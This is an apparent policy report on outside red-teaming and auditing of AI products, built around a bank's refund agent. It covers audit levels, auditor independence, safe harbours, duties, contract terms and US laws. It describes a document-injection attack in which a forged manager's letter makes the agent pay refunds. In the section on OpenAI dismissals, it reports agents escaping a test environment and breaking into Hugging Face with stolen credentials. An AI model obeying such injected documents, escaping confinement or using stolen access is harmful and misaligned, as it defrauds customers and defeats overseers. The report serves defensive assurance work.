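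| Documents and staff | Earlier test records, incident reports and interviews | Whether the vendor's report matches its own records | Flaws that nobody at the vendor has found or written down |
| Model internals | The trained parameters and the signals inside the model; the ability to train it further | Whether a determined expert could remove the model's refusals | How the finished agent behaves at the bank |

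Access to a model's internals gives a tester more ways to attack it. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) argues that testers who can only send inputs and read outputs will miss problems they could find by examining or retraining the model. It also calls for auditors to see documentation, data and the company's own test results. Deeper access matters most when a tester is trying to show that a model *can't* do something dangerous, since a few failed attempts through a chat window may only show that the tester's prompts were weak.

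To show that the bank's agent pays false refunds, a tester needs a dummy account and the payment records. Looking inside the model would add little. The product's logs would help more, because they may include forbidden payment commands that the agent issued but other software happened to block. The bank could ask the vendor for these logs without involving the developer.

Companies have legitimate reasons to limit access. Model parameters are worth stealing, and an agent's logs may contain other customers' data. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) suggests letting a few members of the audit team read sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement, or having an AI system summarise what the auditors can't see directly. The auditors would need some way to check such a summary before relying on it.

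### Do the new assurance levels suit an ordinary vendor?

Brundage and colleagues also propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show readers how far they can rely on an audit. The levels apply to "frontier" developers, whose general-purpose systems are no more than a year behind the best available. At AAL-1, which they consider the peak of current practice, auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. At AAL-2, auditors see more unpublished information, take fewer of the company's statements on trust, and look at risks across the whole company. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones.

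Brundage and colleagues consider the two upper levels, AAL-3 and AAL-4, neither technically nor organisationally feasible for now, and ask for research and pilot projects. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out that the company had deceived them about anything important.

Most of a frontier audit would be excessive for the bank's vendor. Such an audit covers the theft of model parameters, a developer's allocation of computing power, its unreleased systems, and social effects such as addiction to AI. The vendor has no model of its own to steal and may have only a few dozen employees. Auditing its whole organisation could cost more than the bank pays for the agent and still leave the refund tool untested.

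However, two of the paper's ideas would work at any size. An auditor should state what it verified and what it took on trust. "We counted the payments ourselves" gives the bank more assurance than "the vendor told us there were two failures". Audit findings should also lapse automatically when a condition they depend on changes, so that the bank doesn't rely on an old result while it waits for a retest.

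The paper's many contributors include staff of organisations that evaluate or certify AI systems, such as METR, Apollo Research and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company. These organisations would probably gain work if the paper's recommendations were adopted. That doesn't make the paper's audit levels wrong, but developers and buyers, who would pay for the audits, may reasonably want evidence that the higher levels find more flaws. Nobody can make that comparison until audits have been done at those levels.

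*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) presents assessment tools closer to the vendor's scale, designed for ordinary AI systems and tried on a public agency's allocation tool. The tools are a matrix of who is responsible for what at each stage of a system's life, an interview guide to help an outside assessor find out whether those people did their part, and a rubric for rating both the process and its results. An assessor could use them to discover that nobody at the vendor was responsible for retesting after a change of model, but the bank would still need someone to attack the agent.

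### When the tested company chooses and pays

Most companies that want an outside test choose and pay the tester themselves, which gives the tester a reason to keep them happy. The result can then mislead without anyone lying, because the tester might accept a narrow scope, describe a serious flaw in mild terms, or agree that the client need not publish the findings.

Financial auditing is a well-known example. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services. Enron collapsed the following year after concealing large debts. Congress responded in 2002 by barring auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit and creating the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect audit firms. Listed companies still pay their own auditors, so the reform limited the conflict of interest without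 removing it.

AI testing has few rules on assessors' qualifications and independence. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the White House accord of September 2026 requires outside auditors or evaluators without defining who qualifies, what makes them independent or how they should handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore meet the same commitment with assessments of very different quality. Desai gives the example of a firm that helps to design a company's controls and then assesses them. Her firm sells accredited assurance and would benefit from stricter requirements for assessors, but the example does show a weakness in the accord's wording.

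The evaluators have begun to write their own rules. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter of 18 September with more than 100 signatories, concerns outsiders who work inside a frontier company for a time. The signatories want evaluators whom no frontier company owns or governs, who do no other significant business with these companies, and who accept no payment that depends on their findings. They also ask for:

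- several evaluating organisations at each company, free to say where they disagree;
- publication of methods and findings, after a time-limited process for removing sensitive details;
- protection from retaliation, including funding that continues after an unwelcome finding;
- the same access as the company's own highly privileged employees, except to data belonging to customers and other outsiders.

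An ordinary fee from the tested company would satisfy the rule on payment if the amount didn't depend on the result, but the tester might still hope for another contract. The demand for secure funding goes further, though the letter doesn't say who would provide the money.

The forum has also published a fuller standard called AEF-1. Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that its conflict-of-interest rules have large gaps. By his reading, they don't cover an evaluator's recent employment at the tested company, past consulting for it or pending job offers from it. They require disclosure when a competitor owns part of the evaluator but don't expressly forbid a competitor to control it. Donors to an evaluator may hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. The standard also can't stop evaluators from worrying that they will lose access next time if they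 write a harsh report.

Bak-Coleman illustrates this with an invented pair of siblings, one of whom evaluates the other's company while considering a job there. He identifies conflicts of interest that the rules would allow, but doesn't show that any evaluator has softened a finding because of one. Some organisations may also worry less than others about losing future access. In a comment under *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, a member of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, wrote that losing official relationships with developers would be disappointing but wouldn't threaten its existence. The same loss would likely threaten the existence of an evaluator whose entire income comes from testing developers' unreleased models.

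The bank can ask about most of these conflicts before it relies on a report. It would want to know what share of the testing firm's income comes from the vendor, whether the firm helped build the agent's safeguards, and whether the vendor could have stopped the report from reaching customers.

### Separating the tester from the client

The best evidence that changing how auditors are assigned, paid and checked can change what they report comes from a two-year experiment in Gujarat, India, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers instead assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people recheck some of their readings. In the second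 year, they also paid the auditors for accuracy.

Under the usual system, auditors regularly reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. Auditors in the new system were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the limit, and the factories they audited cut their pollution. The researchers changed several things together, so the experiment can't show how much random assignment alone would have achieved. Rechecking is also harder in red-teaming than in pollution auditing, where someone can measure a chimney's emissions again. If a second red team finds a new flaw, that doesn't show the first was dishonest.

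Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh apply a similar idea in *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse*, a Federation of American Scientists memo of 28 September 2026. They propose a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditing firms, oversee them and assign them to AI companies. Companies that opted in would fund the system through fees. An auditor would have less reason to please a developer, since the developer couldn't choose it again the next year.

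The weak point is that participation is voluntary, so a company that expects a bad result can stay out and keep hiring its own testers. The clearinghouse could also be open to political pressure. Garcia and Siegel Singh want private auditors to do the testing partly because, they argue, recent Supreme Court decisions have left federal agencies less independent. But a federal body would still decide who may audit and whom they audit. It would also have to match auditors' skills to products, since an expert on biological weapons would be of little help in testing a product that handles bank refunds.

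Fathom, a US organisation that campaigns for "independent verification organisations", prefers a market of verifiers licensed by a government. In its *Independent Oversight Marketplace for AI*, companies have incentives to prove, through verification, that they meet heightened safety standards. Fathom held a workshop in Paris in February 2026 on how to set up such bodies. Its *Designing Trustworthy Public-Private Verification Frameworks for AI Governance* (2026) describes the approach as based on outcomes and markets.

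According to Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, US Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act on 4 June 2026. The draft, which has no legal force, would have CAISI, the NIST centre that ran the agent hijacking tests, license verification organisations to oversee frontier models for catastrophic risk.

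Competition could encourage verifiers to develop faster and cheaper tests. But if companies can choose their verifier, competition could also reward the one that is easiest to satisfy. The system would then depend on the licensing body checking verifiers' work and withdrawing licences from lax ones. The clearinghouse avoids this problem by assigning clients to auditors, but those auditors have less reason to improve their methods.

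In September, *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) cited a CNN report that leaders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were considering an industry standards body to test advanced models before deployment. The talks followed a July essay by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who suggested a US-led body similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which US brokerage firms fund and which can fine them. Members couldn't choose their own tester, but together they might have considerable influence over the body's standards.

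Governments could also fund assessors. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* warns that many assessors are small and could easily become financially dependent on the companies they assess. The European think tank interface wants the European Union and its member states to support assessors through grants and competitions, and to expand governments' own testing. It also notes that smaller buyers have little leverage to demand assurance from model developers.

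Customers could solve part of that problem by acting together. If the 200 banks that buy the same agent each paid $1,000, they'd have $200,000 to hire a tester they chose. The tester would want to please the banks, which mostly want to know what is wrong with the product. The tester would still need the vendor to grant access, but the vendor would find it harder to refuse 200 customers than one.

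### Who is competent to test?

An independent tester may still be bad at the job. Johnson (2026) reports in *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* that California and dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits, so demand for testers could grow faster than the number of people who can do the work. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) describes AI assurance as fragmented and largely ad hoc, and examines the case for turning it into a profession.

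Britain planned to develop the profession before accrediting firms. The *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, proposed a voluntary code of ethics, a skills framework, and work to identify the information that assurance firms need from their clients. That order makes sense because an accreditor needs an agreed standard to judge firms against, and the standards for AI red-teaming are unfinished. In the meantime, buyers have no official list of competent testers. The government that published the roadmap left office in 2026, so the plans may change.

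Brundage and colleagues want faster action in the United States, through a tiered accreditation programme with endorsements for particular specialities. They also want an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the accounting oversight board, with the power to revoke accreditation. To limit conflicts of interest, they recommend waiting periods for people who move between auditors and AI companies, in either direction. Such waiting periods could worsen the shortage of skilled testers, since many of the people who understand frontier models have worked at the companies that build them.

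Desai notes that technical evaluators understand attacks and model behaviour, while assurance professionals know how to examine controls and evidence, and neither background qualifies someone to assess everything. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company have responded with a joint offering that pairs a SOC 2 examination with AIUC-1 certification, including new tests of the agent every quarter. This is probably the most practical existing option for the bank's vendor, though the vendor would still choose and pay the firms involved.

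The Center for Democracy and Technology, which published Bogen's scale, supports outside assessment but doubts that more of it will automatically help. In *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), it accepts that outsiders could reduce conflicts of interest and bring in wider expertise. It also observes that evaluations often fail to measure what assessors intend, that people will use a system in ways nobody predicted, and that experts disagree about which risks matter most. Accreditation and neutral assignment do not solve any of these problems.

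In a companion article, the Center for Democracy and Technology warns that a badly designed system could neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public. The proposals for frontier models carry some of that risk because they focus on catastrophes, and a vendor could advertise its developer's certificate to customers whose main worry is a leaked account record.

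### The dismissals at OpenAI

Outside testers depend on a company's money and also on its staff, who have to explain how the system works and what went wrong. A dispute at OpenAI in autumn 2026 concerned contact between staff and outside testers.

In July OpenAI disclosed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI asked METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate, and METR released a detailed report in late August. OpenAI had dismissed three researchers by 2 October, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026), and some reports suggested that material had gone to an outside AI safety organisation.

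OpenAI publicly defended its dismissal of Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni on 9 October. It said an investigation had found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and called this a breach of trust. It denied that the dismissals had anything to do with safety concerns or speaking out, but gave no further details (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*).

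The researchers gave a different account. Korbak said that talking to METR was his job, and that OpenAI had told him it fired him for the way he did so. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems monitorable, and the three wrote in a letter that he had carefully removed sensitive details before sharing material. He believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. They feared that OpenAI's internal and external statements about the dismissals would discourage others from disagreeing openly about safety. They also urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside safety monitors into the company.

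The public evidence doesn't settle which account is right. OpenAI hasn't said what information the researchers mishandled, and outsiders can't judge whether Korbak's messages went beyond his job. Companies need rules on sharing confidential material, even with evaluators they invited. But employees who don't know the limits may decide it is safest to tell evaluators as little as possible, and the evaluators would have no way of knowing what they had missed.

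The open letter of 18 September asks for candid, one-to-one conversations between evaluators and staff. Its protection against retaliation covers the evaluators but doesn't mention the employees who speak to them. A contract for testing the bank's agent could fill this gap on a small scale by naming the vendor's engineers who may talk to the testers, listing the subjects that are off limits, and barring the vendor from punishing anyone who answers a question within those limits.

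### Testing without a contract

Some of the most independent testers have no agreement with anyone. A university researcher who finds a way to make the bank's agent reveal account records might be sued for publishing it, but has nothing else to lose. Developers' terms of service often forbid attempts to get around a model's safeguards, and a company can close the account of anyone who tries. Researchers may therefore avoid the most useful tests or keep the results to themselves.

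*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., March 2024) proposed that AI companies make two promises. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would not sue people who test its systems in good faith and follow its rules for reporting flaws. Under a technical safe harbour, it would not suspend their accounts for this testing. More than 350 people signed an accompanying open letter. Companies could still act against real misuse, so someone would have to distinguish researchers from criminals posing as them. The paper suggested that universities or other independent bodies could vet researchers, so that the company under test wouldn't have sole control of that decision.

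US law gives outside researchers only partial protection. Since 2022 the Justice Department has told prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the main federal anti-hacking law. This policy doesn't prevent companies from suing, and it isn't clear that "security research" includes testing a chatbot for bias or bad advice. In October 2024 the US Copyright Office recommended against exempting generative AI research from the rules on bypassing digital locks. It reasoned that researchers' difficulties came mainly from companies' terms and account suspensions, which a copyright exemption wouldn't change. Stanford HAI contrasts this with ordinary software security, where outside testers have more established legal protection.

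Good-faith testers still lacked adequate legal protection in 2026. In January, Brundage and colleagues recommended that policymakers and developers create safe harbours for good-faith research and auditing, provided that auditors follow established practices. They added that someone should still be liable when a careless test causes harm. In September, the signatories of the evaluators' letter were still asking companies for protection against retaliatory lawsuits, even though the letter concerned evaluators whom the companies had invited in.

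A researcher testing the bank's agent would need the same permissions as a hired team but would have no contract granting them. A refund obtained from the live agent with a false story could look exactly like fraud. The bank and its vendor could publish their rules of engagement as an open policy, with one address for reporting flaws. But the researcher could follow every rule and still lose access to the model unless the model's developer also agreed to tolerate the attacks.

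## Who is responsible for testing, fixing and harm?

Permission to test a product doesn't oblige anyone to act on the results. Suppose the bank's fraud staff discover that the customer-service agent will pay a refund based on a forged letter. Someone has to repair the agent, warn the other banks that use it, decide whether to keep it running in the meantime, and cover any losses. If the contract only makes the vendor "responsible for security", the bank and the vendor could disagree about who must do each of these tasks.

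### Five duties

A company that is "responsible" for an AI product may have a duty to test it, to disclose the results, to fix the flaws, to accept the risk that remains, or to answer for harm. A company may have some of these duties without the others. A vendor may promptly fix every flaw that customers report without looking for any itself, or it may test thoroughly and keep the results secret. A developer may be the only party able to correct a model but have no contract with the people the model harmed.

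The duty to accept the remaining risk is the easiest to overlook. No test finds every flaw and some flaws have no known fix, so somebody has to decide whether the agent is still worth running. At the bank, this should be a manager with the authority to switch it off. If nobody decides, the agent keeps running anyway and exposes customers to a risk that nobody has assessed.

### Who should deal with the forged letter?

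The forged letter works only because of choices three companies made. The developer's model takes account of documents in a conversation, which is why it can summarise a letter or apply a policy. The vendor lets customers attach files so that they can send receipts. The bank requires staff approval for refunds above $20, but its policy tells the agent to treat a branch manager's written consent as approval. When a customer attaches a letter containing a manager's invented consent, the agent therefore pays the refund.

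None of these choices is an obvious mistake. The developer couldn't have found the flaw by testing the model alone, because the model has no refund tool. The vendor would also have missed the flaw if it had tested the agent with a standard refund policy that didn't mention branch managers.

One view is that the party best able to fix a flaw should have the duty to do so. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), Guido Calabresi made a related proposal for accident law, which was to place the cost of an accident on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. Barrett, Newman and colleagues (2025) apply a similar principle to AI in the Berkeley profile, *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models*. They give tasks to those who have the information and ability to do them, including organisations that could develop the ability, so an organisation can't escape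 the duty by choosing to stay ignorant.

With the forged letter, all three companies qualify. The bank could delete the sentence about branch managers in minutes. The vendor could make the agent check approvals against the bank's staff system, which might take weeks but would protect other customers too. The developer could train the model to rely less on documents that users supply, which might help thousands of products but would take longer and might not work reliably. The "best" party depends on whether speed or a lasting repair matters more. The principle is also hard to apply before anyone has found the flaw, because nobody knows what repair it will need.

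Another view is that the deployer is responsible because it chose how to use the system. The software trade group BSA, whose members include Microsoft, Salesforce and SAP, partly supported this view in its *Comments on NIST AI Risk Management Framework* (2022). It asked NIST to add that "deployers are responsible for contextual decisions" about how people use AI systems, and to recognise that a customer can create risk by customising a product or using it in ways the developer never intended. NIST's framework, published in January 2023, makes a similar point about risks from how an organisation uses a supplier's product.

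This is a good reason for the bank to accept the remaining risk, since only the bank can decide whether faster refunds are worth some fraud. It is a weaker reason to make the bank find and fix the flaw, because although the bank wrote the policy, it couldn't see how the agent would weigh a customer's attachment against it. Leaving everything to deployers would also give vendors less reason to make their products safe.

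BSA argued more broadly that developers and deployers should share the work. In April 2022 it told NIST that the draft framework seemed to assume that one organisation could see and control a system throughout its life, and that it gave little guidance to companies about to deploy a vendor's system. BSA wanted NIST to describe risk management as a "shared responsibility" but avoid "bright lines" on who does what. It said the right division would depend on the model and on how far the deployer had customised or retrained it.

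BSA's *Comments on the National Institute of Standards and Technology's Request for Information* (2024) later proposed that developers of high-risk systems share information with deployers about the systems' capabilities, known limitations and intended uses. Deployers would then assess their own use and monitor the results. BSA supported red-teaming for systems that pose significant risks but wanted policies to acknowledge that companies can do it internally, because red-teaming may expose confidential information. That May, BSA (2024) also asked NIST to revise the draft Generative AI Profile's recommendations on independent audits.

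Another trade group, the Software & Information Industry Association, made a similar case about a NIST draft on the misuse of AI models. Abbate and Lekas objected that the draft mainly addressed model developers and neglected deployers and the companies between the two.

BSA was right that no single division of responsibility suits every product, and it noticed the gap in NIST's framework before the first version came out. But its proposal depends on developers passing on what they know. Nobody knew about the forged letter, so no list of known limitations would have included it. BSA's members, which mostly sell software to businesses, would benefit from flexible rules that let them keep testing in-house.

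### Assigning the duties for the bank's agent

The responsibility matrix in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* pairs six groups, from leaders and developers to end-users and affected communities, with the stages of a system's life. The researchers left the matrix blank because levels of responsibility may differ between systems.

The grid would need two changes to suit the bank. Its groups are roles within a project, so a "deployer" might be a testing specialist on the same team as the developer, but the bank has to divide the work between companies. Its columns are stages such as data collection and monitoring, which don't show who discloses a flaw or pays for the harm. The version below replaces the stages with the five duties.

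| Duty | Model developer | Vendor | Bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| To test | Tests the model | Leads: tests the whole agent with the bank's settings | Supplies its settings and examples of past fraud; tests its own approval process |
| To disclose results | Tells vendors about flaws and changes in the model | Leads: tells the bank about every failure that could affect it | Reports suspicious refunds and any flaws it finds |
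| To fix | Corrects the model where it can | Leads: repairs the agent, or adds a safeguard if the developer can't correct the model | Limits the damage meanwhile, for example by switching refunds off |
| To accept the remaining risk | Decides whether to release the model | Lists what it has not fixed | Leads: a named senior manager decides in writing whether to run the agent |
| To answer for harm | Compensates others as far as its contracts and the law require | Compensates the bank as far as the contract and the law require | Leads: compensates its customers, then seeks a share from the vendor |

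The vendor leads on the first three duties because it can run the complete agent and has a contract with each of the other two companies. In the forged letter case, it would test the agent with the bank's actual policy and tell the bank that the agent accepts invented approvals. The bank would delete the sentence the same day, and the vendor would build the check against staff records. A manager at the bank would then decide whether to restore the sentence.

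The vendor may object that it has the most work despite being the smallest of the three companies. It would probably raise its price, and the bank might prefer to do more of the testing itself. The companies can reassign a duty, but one of them should always lead it.

The researchers' early testing offers only limited support for this approach. They tried the method on two systems. They interviewed four people at a large private firm about a tool that labelled business documents, and seven at a public agency about the housing tool. The firm had already withdrawn its tool, and the agency was still testing its own. The researchers also presented the method to two practitioners from large financial companies, who thought it would be usable and effective.

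The interviews did uncover problems. One participant described the document tool as "building something that no one was asking for", and leaders had pressed for it despite little evidence that it was feasible. But the researchers collected no data on how either system performed and didn't return to see whether anything had improved, so the pilots can't show whether a completed grid prevents failures. The researchers acknowledge that showing effectiveness would take a longer study.

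The interviews also suggest that a grid naming individuals could soon be out of date. Four of the eleven people had more than one role, and three successive teams had worked on the housing tool. The bank should instead name a post, such as the head of payments, and require whoever takes the post to confirm the duties.

### Contract terms

The grid has no legal force unless the companies put it into a contract. NIST's advice on contracts covers some of the relevant subjects, but the contract's wording determines what the bank can demand. The periods below are only examples.

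| Term | Weak version | Stronger version |
|---|---|---|
| Right to test | The bank may read the vendor's testing policy | The bank, or a tester it hires, may attack a test copy twice a year and after major changes |
| Notice of model changes | The vendor may update the service at any time | The vendor gives 30 days' notice and keeps the old model available meanwhile, except in an emergency |
| Deadline for repair | The vendor makes reasonable efforts | The vendor adds a safeguard within one day if a flaw lets money out, and a tested repair within 30 days |
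| Sharing of findings | The vendor provides a summary on request | The vendor reports any serious flaw within three days, including one that another customer found |
| Indemnity | The vendor pays no more than one year's fees | The limit is higher if the vendor hid a known flaw or missed a repair deadline |

The terms depend on one another. A right to test is of little use if the vendor can ignore the findings, and a repair deadline needs a starting point, such as the day the bank reports the flaw. The parties also have to agree on what counts as a repair. If the developer can't correct the model, the vendor might meet the deadline by blocking refunds that rely on an attachment.

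Promising notice of model changes is difficult because the vendor may not control those changes. If the developer gives the vendor two weeks' notice before withdrawing a model, the vendor can't guarantee the bank 30 days' notice. The vendor would need matching terms from the developer, or the right to switch refunds off until someone has tested the replacement.

Suppose a bank pays an AI vendor $60,000 a year and loses $250,000 to forged letters. If the contract limits the vendor's liability to one year's fees, the bank bears at least $190,000, even if the vendor was entirely at fault. The vendor may also argue that the bank's own policy caused the loss. The contract could avoid this dispute by setting out how the two will split losses from failures that neither caused alone.

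Even a generous indemnity is worth only what the vendor can pay. A small vendor that owed money to 200 banks for the same flaw could go bankrupt, so the bank should ask whether the vendor has insurance for such losses. An indemnity also cannot restore a customer's privacy after a leak, so the terms on testing and repair matter more.

### Why small buyers rarely get these terms

Most contracts for AI products are confidential, so nobody knows exactly how often buyers obtain such terms, but a small buyer has several disadvantages. The vendor usually offers a standard contract and may prefer losing a $60,000 customer to paying lawyers to rewrite it. If 200 banks each negotiated a different repair deadline, the vendor would struggle to keep track of them. The vendor has also probably accepted the developer's standard terms and can't offer rights that it doesn't have.

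Some buyers also couldn't use the testing rights they obtained. A bank without staff who can attack an AI system gains little from permission to do so, unless it can afford to hire a tester.

US bank regulators acknowledged in *Interagency Guidance on Third-Party Relationships* (2023) that banks may lack bargaining power. If a bank can't negotiate the terms it wants, they advise it to understand the resulting risks and consider whether it can accept them. The bank might choose another supplier, do the work in-house or negotiate as a group with other banks.

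A bank that has to accept the standard contract can still limit what it lets the agent do. For example, it could start with read-only access and allow refunds only after the vendor provides adequate test results.

### When one flaw affects many vendors

A flaw in a developer's model can affect every product built on it, as can a flaw in a shared component of ordinary software. In December 2021 researchers disclosed a severe flaw in Log4j, a free logging component used in a vast number of products. Many organisations didn't know which of their products contained Log4j, so they had to search their systems for it.

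The usual way to handle a security flaw in software is coordinated disclosure. Whoever finds the flaw privately tells the software's maker, which prepares a fix before anyone publishes the details. If the flaw affects many makers, a coordinator such as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University can contact them all.

This method is harder to apply to an AI model. The bank's staff can see that the agent accepted a forged letter, but they can't tell whether the model, the vendor's instructions or both caused the failure. The vendor would have to try the attack with different instructions, and perhaps with another model, before it knew whom to tell. Even then, the model's developer might not be able to fix the problem completely. Other developers' models may have the same weakness, and the vendor has no contract with those companies.

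*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes standard flaw reports and better infrastructure for distributing them to everyone affected. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin et al., 2026) summarises comments to CAISI on the security of AI agents. Commenters widely agreed that ordinary cybersecurity practices remain relevant but need adapting, and they saw a role for government in helping organisations share information.

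Whoever coordinates the warnings has to decide how much to reveal. Full details could leak, just as a shared red-team report could. But if the developer waits for a perfect fix, criminals who already know the attack can keep using it. Barrett and colleagues suggest leaving security vulnerabilities out of public documents but making the details available to auditors or to organisations that collect and share security information.

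Banks already have such an organisation, the Financial Services Information Sharing and Analysis Center. If the bank reported the forged letter there, the center could advise its members to stop their agents from accepting written approvals as attachments. Members could follow that advice without seeing the letter. The advice wouldn't reach hospitals or shops that use the same model, so the developer would still need to warn its other customers.

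The contract can require the vendor to report flaws to both the developer and the bank, but it can't require the developer to warn anyone else, because the developer hasn't signed it.

### Laws that refer to testing or frameworks

A voluntary framework can gain legal force if a law rewards companies for following it. The *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*, in force since 1 January 2026, does this. A court cannot hold a company liable under the act if the company discovers its own violation through testing, "including adversarial testing or red-team testing".

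Following NIST's Generative AI Profile gives a company more limited protection. To use this defence, the company must both substantially comply with the latest version, or with another recognised framework, and discover the violation through an internal review. If NIST revises the profile, Texas companies relying on it would have to follow the new version.

The defence is of limited use to the bank. Most of the act's bans on private companies require intent, such as deploying AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully or to encourage someone to commit a crime. A bank whose agent pays out on a forged letter violates none of these bans. Red-teaming also seems unlikely to reveal a company's own intent to it, although it might reveal what an employee had designed a system to do. A federally insured bank already complies with the section on discrimination if it obeys federal and state banking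 laws.

The act gives companies a reason to share findings. The defence also covers a violation that a company learns of through feedback from a developer, a deployer or anyone else who believes one has occurred, so a vendor's warning could protect the bank. But the defence doesn't expressly require the company to fix what it found. The pressure to fix comes mainly from a separate provision that gives companies 60 days to correct a violation before the state's attorney general can sue. Each violation that a company can't correct carries a penalty of $80,000 to $200,000.

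Colorado's 2024 AI Act would have given a defence to companies that found a violation through red-teaming or certain other methods, corrected it, and otherwise followed NIST's framework or an equivalent. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) explains that the act will never take effect because Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on 14 May 2026. According to another law firm, Ogletree Deakins, the new law drops the earlier act's duty of care and its requirements for risk management programmes and impact assessments.

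The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) instead focuses on disclosure. It covers automated technology that materially influences decisions about matters such as jobs, housing and lending. The duties it gives developers and deployers don't include red-teaming or mention NIST. Developers, including companies that sell such technology, must tell deployers about known limitations and risks, and about updates likely to affect a product's performance. They must also keep version records for at least three years.

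These duties resemble the bank's terms on findings and model changes, but a small buyer wouldn't have to negotiate for them. Their weakness is that they cover what is "known", so a vendor that has red-teamed its product has more to disclose than one that hasn't, and the law may give a cautious vendor a reason not to test. The law probably doesn't cover the refund agent anyway, because it excludes low-stakes, routine decisions, but it would cover an agent that helped to decide who gets a loan.

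The new law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. A pending challenge by xAI could delay it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). Mills (2026) reported in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* that enforcement was suspended after xAI sued over the 2024 act. The attorney general's October draft rules still kept the January date.

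In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) asked that businesses get at least twelve months to adapt after the final rules are published. The attorney general had offered only to focus enforcement on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapt. Crenshaw objected that this promise wouldn't bind future decisions.

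An Illinois law signed in July will require large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits from 2028 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). The law may cover the developer of the bank's model, but it doesn't require anyone to test the vendor's agent.

### Purchasing rules and bank guidance

Governments can also require testing of the AI they buy. The US Office of Management and Budget issued two memoranda on AI in April 2025. Under M-25-21, federal agencies must test "high-impact" AI before they deploy it, in conditions that reflect its expected use. If an agency can't see a vendor's model or data, it must still test the system another way, such as by querying the service or giving the vendor test data to run.

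The companion memorandum on purchasing, M-25-22, directs agencies to write contracts that let them keep testing and monitoring what they buy. The bank can't invoke either document. But its vendor, if it also sells to federal agencies, may already have accepted terms that it would tell a small bank are impossible.

In *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), the Federal Reserve told banks to validate their own use of vendors' models, even when the vendor keeps the details secret. It told them to obtain the vendor's test results and compare the model's outputs with actual outcomes at the bank. Regulators have updated their advice on models since then, so a bank using an agent built on a language model would have to check whether the current version covers it.

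Such guidance doesn't have the force of law, but a bank has more reason to take it seriously than most companies have to follow a NIST profile, because examiners visit banks and can act against unsafe practices. A small bank could also tell a vendor during negotiations that it has to show its regulator evidence about the agent.

### Does buying from a vendor excuse the deployer?

Courts and regulators have given deployers little reason to think that buying a chatbot from a vendor frees them from responsibility for what it says. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after he had travelled. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay about C$812, including interest and fees. A small-claims decision doesn't bind other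 courts, and no vendor was a party to the case, but the tribunal's reasoning would apply equally to a chatbot that a company had bought.

In 2025 Pennsylvania's attorney general announced a settlement with Home365, a property-management company, over allegations that included delayed repairs at rental homes. The attorney general's office linked the delays to the company's use of an AI platform. Using AI didn't excuse Home365 from its obligations to tenants. Because the case ended in a settlement, no court decided how to divide the blame between a deployer and a vendor.

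Bank regulators stated explicitly in their 2023 guidance that using a third party doesn't reduce a bank's responsibility to operate safely and obey the law. This makes sense from the customer's side, because someone whose account record leaked chose the bank and has probably never heard of the vendor or the developer.

A vendor may also be liable. In July 2024 a federal judge in California allowed a job applicant, Derek Mobley, to pursue discrimination claims against Workday, which sells hiring software, on the theory that the company acted as an agent of the employers that used the software. The judge did not decide whether Workday had discriminated.

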